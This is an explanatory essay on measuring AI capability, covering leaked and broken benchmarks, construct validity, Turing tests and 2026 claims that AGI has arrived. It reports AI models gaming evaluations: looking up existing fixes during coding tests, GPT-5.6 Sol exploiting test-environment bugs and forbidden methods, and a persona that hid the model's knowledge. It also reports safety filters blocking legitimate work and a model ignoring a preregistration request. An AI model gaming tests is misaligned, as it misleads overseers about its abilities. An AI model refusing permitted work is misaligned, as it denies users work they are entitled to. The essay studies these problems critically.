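A model may score lower on a new version of a benchmark because the old questions leaked, or simply because the new ones are harder, as the new ImageNet pictures probably were. A leak is more likely if one model's score falls much further than the scores of models that used to do about as well. When the new version alters the old questions, a lower score may also mean that the model relies on familiar wording. This is different from memorising, but the old score would still have overstated how well the model handles unfamiliar questions.

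Answers can also leak during the test. Hyrax (2026) describes an experiment by Cursor, a maker of coding software, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had found the existing fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor closed off these sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the 63% refers to the same run, tasks with a looked-up fix contributed about 55 points to the original score. Access to the fixes inflated that score by only about 14 points, though, because the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks by itself.

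### Tests that mark answers wrongly

A program usually marks coding tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the model sees a description of the bug but not the tests that its fix must pass. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description.
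- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could not pass any of these without inside knowledge, the highest score it could get without that knowledge would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a detail from the project's later release notes that the tests required but the task description did not. Near the top of this benchmark, a higher score could reflect more exposure to the answers rather than more skill.

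OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken. A separate review, in which five engineers looked at each suspicious task, classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

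If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these had tests that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. For others, the model may have guessed what the tests required or known the original fix.

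Auditing only the tasks that models fail will mostly reveal tests that are too strict. To find tests that are too lenient, an assessor must also inspect the solutions that passed. *What's in a Benchmark?* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 7.8% of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong. At that rate, a score of 80% would include about six percentage points for wrong fixes.

### Errors in the answer key

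Even a flawless marking program gives the wrong result if the official answer is wrong. Epoch AI's FrontierMath originally had 350 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human checks, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original set in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

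If each of those errors had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the first version. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the correction raised all the scores and left the rankings mostly unchanged. The old scores were therefore mostly reliable for choosing the best model, but they understated how much hard mathematics AI could do.

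Strong models make errors in an answer key easier to find. If several models independently reach the same answer and it differs from the key, someone should check the key. A person has to make the final decision because models often share mistakes, and a key that followed their consensus would mark those mistakes as correct.

### Rule-breaking and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed widely because METR counted cheating in three ways. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

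| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | over 270 hours | not given |

How a tester counts cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards the six attempts.

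Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense for someone who wants work done within the rules, since the attempt gives them nothing useful. But it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly if it had tried. Discarding cheating attempts avoids guessing what would have happened, but for Sol it removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures something different from the skill the tasks were meant to test, though a person worried about what a model can get away with may want to know it.

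Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under the usual rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating had counted as success, it would have been far ahead of both. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure. It concluded from Sol's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR wrote that this had not changed its conclusions.

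Even 11.3 hours could be too high, since METR could only penalize the cheating it detected. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks, as Cursor did with SWE-bench Pro, is better than choosing a scoring rule. If that is impossible, a tester should publish the result under every reasonable rule, as METR did.

### Whether the test measures the ability it names

All these repairs could leave a test that works perfectly and measures the wrong thing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The 29 expert reviewers recorded, among other things:

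| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| defined the ability they tested | 78.2% |
| gave some evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
| compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Among the benchmarks that gave a definition, 47.8% used one that was unclear or that experts dispute. Even well-written questions can be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, whose writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on it is weak evidence of how a model would cope with larger numbers. They recommend sampling tasks from the whole range the test is supposed to cover, and separately testing any other skills the questions require.

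*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far in concluding from this review that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". A benchmark may measure the right thing even if its makers never checked, and the review found missing evidence more often than evidence of failure. Some of the percentages also depend on the reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well. Still, anyone who uses a score to make a claim about an ability is responsible for showing that the score supports it.

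*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested validity by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If the benchmarks are valid, two tests of reasoning should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of knowledge. But for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks with different labels often agreed about as closely as those with the same label. Among safety benchmarks, even those with the same label often agreed only weakly. Rankings from one measure based on BBQ, a benchmark meant to detect social bias, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A model could therefore appear to have become less biased when it had mainly become better at reasoning.

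Model size is another possible explanation for the results on reasoning and knowledge. The models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything. Kearns found that a common factor extracted from benchmark scores often just reflects model size. His alternative method treats size as a cause of several abilities, and those abilities as causes of the scores. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than earlier size-based methods did. If Desai and colleagues compared only models of similar size, tests of reasoning and knowledge might be more distinct. Until someone shows this, a higher "reasoning" score is better evidence of general improvement than of improvement in reasoning specifically.

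### From passing tests to doing the work

Few studies connect benchmark results with what happens when people use a system. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers, of which 83% measured technical performance, 30% included a human-centred evaluation, and 15% did both.

Software offers some of the best evidence, because a project's own standards provide a second test. According to *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), many fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests failed their project's wider checks because of their style or because they broke something else. AI agents also tended to make superficial changes to a single file, where human developers would have changed more. A team that has to rewrite such a fix saves less time than the score suggests.

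If 7.8% of the fixes that pass the tests are wrong at every level of skill, a 10-point rise in the score still means that the share of correct fixes rises by about nine points. The problem becomes serious if that percentage grows with the score, as one would expect when developers train models to satisfy the tests. An assessor can check this by giving fixes from an older and a newer model to the people who maintain the software, without saying which is which, and counting how many from each they would accept.

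Mathematicians have tried a similar check. FrontierMath marks only the final answer, whereas Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a two-day meeting at Harvard where experts reviewed complete proofs by AI. They accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. The C– is much less impressive than the 88% that Digital Applied reports for Claude Fable 5 on the hardest part of the corrected FrontierMath. The two tests used different problems, so the gap cannot show how much marking only the answers inflates a score, but it is a reason not to treat 88% as a measure of research ability.

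### The case for imperfect benchmarks

Much of the progress on benchmarks remains after these checks. Opus 4.8 still solved 73% of SWE-bench Pro without access to earlier fixes, and models that scored higher on the old ImageNet test also scored higher on the new one. Errors in a benchmark can hide progress as well as exaggerate it, as FrontierMath showed.

A flawed benchmark can also rank models correctly if its flaws affect them all alike. Suppose 30% of a test's tasks are broken, and model A can solve 90% of the sound tasks and model B 80%.

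| | Score if neither passes a broken task | Score if only B passes half the broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 63% | 63% |
| Model B | 56% | 71% |

In the middle column, both scores are too low but the better model still leads. In the last column, B leads because it has seen some of the fixes before. It is therefore more useful to check whether the broken tasks affect the models differently than to count them.

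A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two systems, but not for judging how close either is to human level. The first version of FrontierMath ranked models much as the corrected version does, but its scores would have badly misled readers about how close the models were to expert mathematicians.

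## Judging general capability as a whole

A benchmark score compares a system with people only on the benchmark's tasks. People who want to judge a system as a whole can question it about anything, use it for their own work, or compare its output with professionals' work. Human judges can notice things no test designer thought of, but they can also be badly wrong.

### The imitation game

Alan Turing proposed the best-known holistic test of machine intelligence in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing intended the test to be broad, so the interrogator can ask about almost any subject.

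In an easier version of the Turing test, the interrogator talks to only one witness and decides whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. A year later, Jones and Bergen ran the full version, which is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person.

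Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, half of them as interrogator. In each round, the interrogator chatted with a human and a machine side by side on the screen for up to five minutes. The results come from 1,023 games, in which an interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human 50% of the time.

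| Machine | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The 73% comes from 254 games, so its margin of error is about six points. ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators were not just guessing. GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the people it competed with, at least in short conversations with strangers.

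The result is much weaker evidence about intelligence. The model's persona instructions were to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, keep most replies under five words, and not claim wide knowledge. Without them, the same model did half as well. Jones and Bergen think it makes no difference whether the behaviour comes from the model or the prompt, since a developer could train the persona into the model. That is a good answer if the question is whether machines can pass for people. But if a system does better by hiding what it knows, the test is a poor measure of how much it can do.

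The interrogators rarely tested ability either. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were more accurate when they wrote something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test directly measures how humanlike a system is, not how intelligent it is. They suggest longer games and expert interrogators, which would make it harder to pass on style alone.

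### The argument that AGI has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego (2026) argue that it does. The Turing test is only the first part of their case. They informally define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they explain that we infer other people's understanding from what they do and say, without looking inside their heads, and that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". Philosophers call this method inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for all the evidence.

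The evidence comes in three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the university.

| Tier | What it takes | Do leading language models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | basic literacy and adequate conversation | yes |
| Expert | gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | yes |
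| Superhuman | revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | not needed, since few people meet it |

Chen and colleagues then reject requirements that they consider unfair to machines. They argue that models can be intelligent even though they make things up, since people have false memories. Models' lack of a body does not disqualify them either, because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Nor does it matter that models wait for a request before acting, as the Oracle of Delphi did the same. Models also need far more examples than a child does, but the paper compares this to chess, where a master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year.

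The demand for fair comparison is the best part of the argument. Someone who denies that a system is generally intelligent because of one silly mistake is applying a standard that no person meets. The evidence for the expert tier is less secure because much of it comes from competitions and exams, which raise the same doubts as benchmarks about what they measure.

### Objections to the argument

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, raises an old problem for any definition of intelligence based on behaviour. A table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would behave perfectly but have no intelligence. He accepts that such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but he thinks it still proves that good answers are not enough. This objection is less damaging to inferring intelligence from the behaviour of real systems, because no real system is such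 a table.

Maudlin also argues that the inference must consider everything we know, including how a system was made. Suppose that 80% of students with mathematical talent can solve a certain problem, and 1% of those without it. If an unaided student solves the problem, the odds that the student is talented go up by a factor of 80. Now suppose that a model with general mathematical ability would also solve the problem 80% of the time, but a model without it would solve it 40% of the time because it trained on many similar problems. A correct solution then raises the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of only 2, so it is fair to treat the two solutions differently. But an assessor can reduce the 40% by setting problems unlike anything in the training data, and success on those should count for much more. Maudlin would not call a system intelligent on the basis of its output alone,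 however good.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They write that the term originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that high scores on well-known tasks don't establish such competence. The history supports them only partly. Legg and Hutter did define intelligence over a wide range of environments, but Legg and Goertzel's early description of AGI is close to the one Chen and colleagues use.

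They also cite economic evidence, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about ability, because companies took decades to reorganise their work around electricity, and a very capable AI system could spread just as slowly.

The best evidence Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that different processes can produce similar behaviour. But expressing confidence is also behaviour, and testers can measure this difference by recording it.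 The study is therefore a better argument for observing more of a system's behaviour than for rejecting behaviour as evidence.

Other philosophers on Daily Nous found gaps in Chen and colleagues' replies to objections. Daniel Story points out that they define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the requirement to perform tasks that need a body as biased towards humans. Will Conner thinks that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and that comparing models to an oracle does not show otherwise. Conner is right that their reply needs more argument. The reply about the chess master also depends on how intelligence is defined, since by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

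The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself. It treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. That seems about right for the models of early 2026. They had a good claim to be AGI if the term means broad competence comparable to an individual person's, without requiring them to learn quickly or act unprompted. If the term includes either requirement, the argument does not show that they qualified.

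### One expert's trial of a new model

Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and tested whether it was AGI. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he first gave his definition, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He then set it a variety of hard tasks, including these:

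| Request | Result | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console | six playable games on the first try, without public instructions | none reported |
| Launch a business that earns $20,000 a year and takes 20 minutes of his time a month | a service telling equipment sellers about planned public projects, based on agendas from 201 local governments | he stopped it before launch |
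| Recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 | a website covering the 35 major works on the reading list | the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was childish |
| Do original research on entrepreneurship | a paper on how registration fees affect the number of new companies | it ran to 182 pages, and the model never preregistered the study as he had asked |

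The research paper estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students, but not publishable. It was long because the model answered every objection with a new analysis and never cut anything. He judged the model to be "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

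A fixed marking scheme would probably have missed some of the most useful observations here. The Auden website contained no major errors that Mollick could find, so a fact-checker would have passed a version he considered almost unusable. The model could fix such problems in minutes once he pointed them out, but it didn't identify them by itself, which is very useful to know when deciding how much supervision it needs.

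The trial is much weaker evidence about "most intellectual tasks". Mollick chose tasks that interested him and that he could describe in a sentence or two. Even if an assessor drew five tasks at random and the system succeeded at all five, the assessor could be 95% sure only that its success rate on such tasks was above 55%, because a system with a 55% success rate has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Mollick also knew that he was judging an AI, and no human expert attempted the same tasks for comparison. No person had fully checked the research paper, and he ended the business experiment before the model had to find customers, the part that would have shown most about whether it could pursue a goal over months.

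His verdict is also too coarse to record progress. In April 2025, Mollick said that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly be seen as a form of "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and he used the same phrase 19 months later for a much stronger model. The progress does show in his descriptions of the models' weaknesses, which changed over that time from simple errors and invented facts to poor taste and a failure to edit.

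### How far to trust an impression

People can misjudge even the effect of AI on their own daily work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the programmers could choose not to use it.

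For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and results work out as follows.

| Source | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 minutes |
| Economists' prediction | 61 minutes |
| Programmers' prediction | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' belief after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The programmers therefore believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the speedup they believed they had. Becker and colleagues warn that the result applies to people who know their projects very well, using the tools of early 2025, and doesn't show that AI is unhelpful elsewhere.

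METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

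For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that take an hour each, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 15% of the programmer's time. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving. METR therefore thinks the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

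As trials became harder to run, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project. METR (2026) looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic, or may have overcorrected.

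The error of 40 percentage points may not apply to every impression of AI. The programmers had to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, which they never observed, whereas someone judging whether a finished report is good can read the report. Judgements of quality may therefore be more reliable than judgements of time saved, especially if the judge can compare the report with one by a professional.

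### Blind comparison by professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created the tasks from their own work. People from the same occupation then read each task and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, at least one of them by a human expert. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

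Two professionals who judged the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. If each simply had to say which of two pieces was better, they would agree half the time by guessing, so 71% is not very high. Suppose that one piece really is better, and each judge independently identifies it with probability q. Then

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71, \quad \text{which gives } q \approx 0.82$$

because two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong. A single judge would be right about 82% of the time, and the majority of three judges about 92% of the time. GDPval used three judges for each piece of work by a model. The calculation is too optimistic if judges share a bias, such as a liking for attractive slides, and some disagreements are about taste and have no right answer.

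The judges were not completely blind, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed models' names from file names but did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A judge's opinion of AI could therefore have influenced how they marked such work.

GDPval's tasks also leave out much of what makes professional work hard. The instructions supply all the context, and the model gets one attempt and doesn't have to talk to a client or use a company's own software. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. A result near 50% therefore suggests that a model given a full brief produced documents about as good as a professional's, but it doesn't mean that the model could do about half of the professional's job.

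Since expert judges are expensive, researchers have also tried AI judges. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that three AI judges agreed with one another on GDPval tasks between 72.3% and 77.2% of the time. How often AI judges agree with human experts matters more than this higher agreement among themselves, because models often make the same mistakes.

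### Fixing the criteria beforehand

A judge who decides what counts as AGI after seeing a system can find a reason to say yes or no. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, tried to prevent this with a public bet. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks in December 2024 and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. They described four of the tasks as suitable for ordinary adults, two as requiring expertise, and four as a challenge for the most proficient humans.

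| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging, accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| Most proficient humans | write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check |

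The eight-task threshold is stricter than it looks, because a system that managed all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the last four. Even if one of those was converting the proofs, the system would also have to write a prize-quality book or screenplay or make a Nobel-quality discovery. Hardly anyone could do that, so a system could fall short of eight tasks and still be AGI by most definitions.

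Marcus and Brundage left the decision to a panel of judges whom both must accept. The judges can take months and consult anyone. They can count a task as possible even if nobody has built a system for it, provided that building one would take no more than about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. Phrases such as "Pulitzer-caliber" leave much room for disagreement. The mathematical task was also vague, but it was made more exact after a discussion with mathematicians and now requires success on 20 out of 20 papers.

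Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. In an ordinary bet, those odds would make sense for him only if he were at least 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, however, 54 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

An assessor who wanted to repeat Mollick's trial with better safeguards could proceed as follows:

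1. Write down the definition of AGI, the share of tasks that the system must do well, and what result would count against it.
2. Ask people in many occupations to supply tasks, and draw some of them at random.
3. Give the same tasks, with the same time and tools, to people who have the relevant skills.
4. Remove names and obvious habits of style, and mix the results together.
5. Have at least three professionals judge each pair separately, before any discussion.
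6. Publish how the judges voted and why, including the minority's reasons.

If a system matched or beat the human on 60 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would be about 50% to 70%. This is barely enough to support a claim about "most" tasks, so a handful of demonstrations can establish very little.

The judges should also give a separate verdict under each of several definitions of general intelligence, such as one based on breadth and one based on coping with new situations.

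### Leaving the decision to a list or a panel

Forecasters predicting when AGI will arrive face the same choice, because they need a rule for deciding that it has arrived. A long-running Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert interrogators, assemble a model car from instructions, and do very well on a broad exam and a set of programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks when most members of an expert panel will agree that AGI exists.

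The two rules can give dates many years apart even if everyone expects the same technical progress. Suppose a system will pass all the tests on a list in 2030. On a panel of five experts, one would recognise AGI in 2028, others in 2030, 2036 and 2045, and the fifth never. The list gives 2030, but a majority of the panel would not recognise AGI until 2036. The difference comes from the experts' standards, which may also rise as they get used to better systems.

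A list of requirements is easier to check than a panel's judgement, but it can become a worse test over time. Exams that seemed demanding when somebody wrote the question may become easy, while an item such as the model car can delay the answer for reasons that have little to do with thinking. A panel can disregard such problems and consider evidence that nobody foresaw, but forecasters then have to predict the experts' judgement as well as the machines' performance.

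For a time, OpenAI and Microsoft were also supposed to rely on an expert panel to settle whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology lasted until AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to want it declared late. Originally, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Willison quotes a report that the two companies had tied AGI to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration it made.

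Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that a contractual threshold changes the companies' incentives even when the technology stays the same, and may reward delay or vagueness about what a system can do. An independent panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its members would still have to agree on a definition, and they may never get to do so. Willison was already describing the AGI clause as defunct in April 2026, about six months after OpenAI announced the panel.

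## Assessing one claim with both methods: GPT-6 Astra in 2026

Two executives, not an expert panel using an agreed list of tests, made the claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He was more definite in an interview quoted in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026): "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

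Business Standard noted that OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning after Astra saturated the benchmark.

Huang had already said in March that "we've achieved AGI", according to Jacobs (2026) in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*. His interviewer, Lex Fridman, had defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang counted companies that succeed only briefly, but he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. By that standard, AGI had arrived six months before Astra, so his September post either used a stricter standard that he didn't state or repeated his earlier claim.

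Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that his post mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors behind Astra and 400,000 more to come. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* adds that he had recently called the term AGI effectively meaningless. His commercial interest is a reason to judge the claim by the evidence rather than his word, though it doesn't make the claim false.

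### The scores

Astra's results range from nearly perfect to very poor.

| Test | Score | Reported by | Tasks and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 97.6% | OpenAI | very hard mathematics problems with a definite answer |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | OpenAI | operating a computer; offline tasks only, with partial credit |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% | OpenAI | expert-level questions; the model could use tools |
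| AutomationBench | 41.4% | OpenAI | business workflows that run across several applications |
| GDPx | 9.6% | SemiAnalysis, November 2026 | professional tasks of up to eight hours, run in OpenAI's Codex software |

The first four scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives each model's best result across reasoning effort settings. Live Science reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published page gave 99.9%. The discrepancy aroused suspicion, but the practice of reporting the best result probably explains it, since both numbers appear in ARC Prize's results at different effort settings.

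Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with slightly different prompts, software or computing power to get the highest score. They also noticed that OpenAI had changed Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. These are good reasons for outside testing, but differences this small cannot explain a range from 97.6% to 9.6%.

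### How one model can score both 98% and 10%

The percentages are not on the same scale, since each depends on how hard the test's makers chose to make the tasks. The tests also differ in how much the model has to find out for itself. A FrontierMath problem contains everything the model needs to know. GDPx's finance tasks are set in a mock private equity deal, in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to find the relevant facts among some 2,000 files, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, designed GDPx this way because OpenAI's earlier GDPval supplied all the context in the prompt.

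Partial credit raises some of the scores, so Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld does not mean that it completes 72.6% of tasks. Suppose each computer task has ten equal parts. A model could get 70% by finishing seven tasks in ten and failing the rest completely, or by doing seven parts of every task and finishing none. The second model would be of little use to someone who wanted it to work unsupervised.

Astra's safety filters probably lowered its GDPx score, because they can stop it from doing legitimate work in some fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 12%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9% and Astra third. Astra ranks first if cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields where the filters intervene, are excluded. SemiAnalysis thinks this ranking better reflects its "subjective impressions" of the models,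 according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo*. Holistic judgement helped the testers interpret the score, but if they prefer a ranking because it agrees with their impressions, they can't also use it to confirm those impressions. Counting the tasks Astra refused would be a better way to check how much the filters affected its score.

The order of the top three is uncertain. GDPx has 206 tasks, and if each were pass or fail, a score near 10% would have a standard error of about two percentage points. The real error is somewhat different because some fields give continuous marks, each score averages three attempts, and all 11 fields have equal weight, as Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains. Still, the gap of 2.4 points between first and third is too small to mean much.

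Astra's low total is not just the result of a few disasters. It scored zero in law, as every model did, and zero in finance, where only Gemini 4 Carbon scored anything. Its average over the other nine fields was still only

$$9.6\% \times \frac{11}{9} \approx 11.7\%$$

Judging what this means for AGI requires knowing how human specialists do in the same eight hours. Astra is far from matching them if they finish nearly every task, but about halfway there if they finish a fifth. Tamindir also warns that the tasks were written by 14 companies that sell training data to AI developers. These companies could gain from a test that makes more training look necessary, and some developers may already have bought similar material from them.

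### Astra against its rivals

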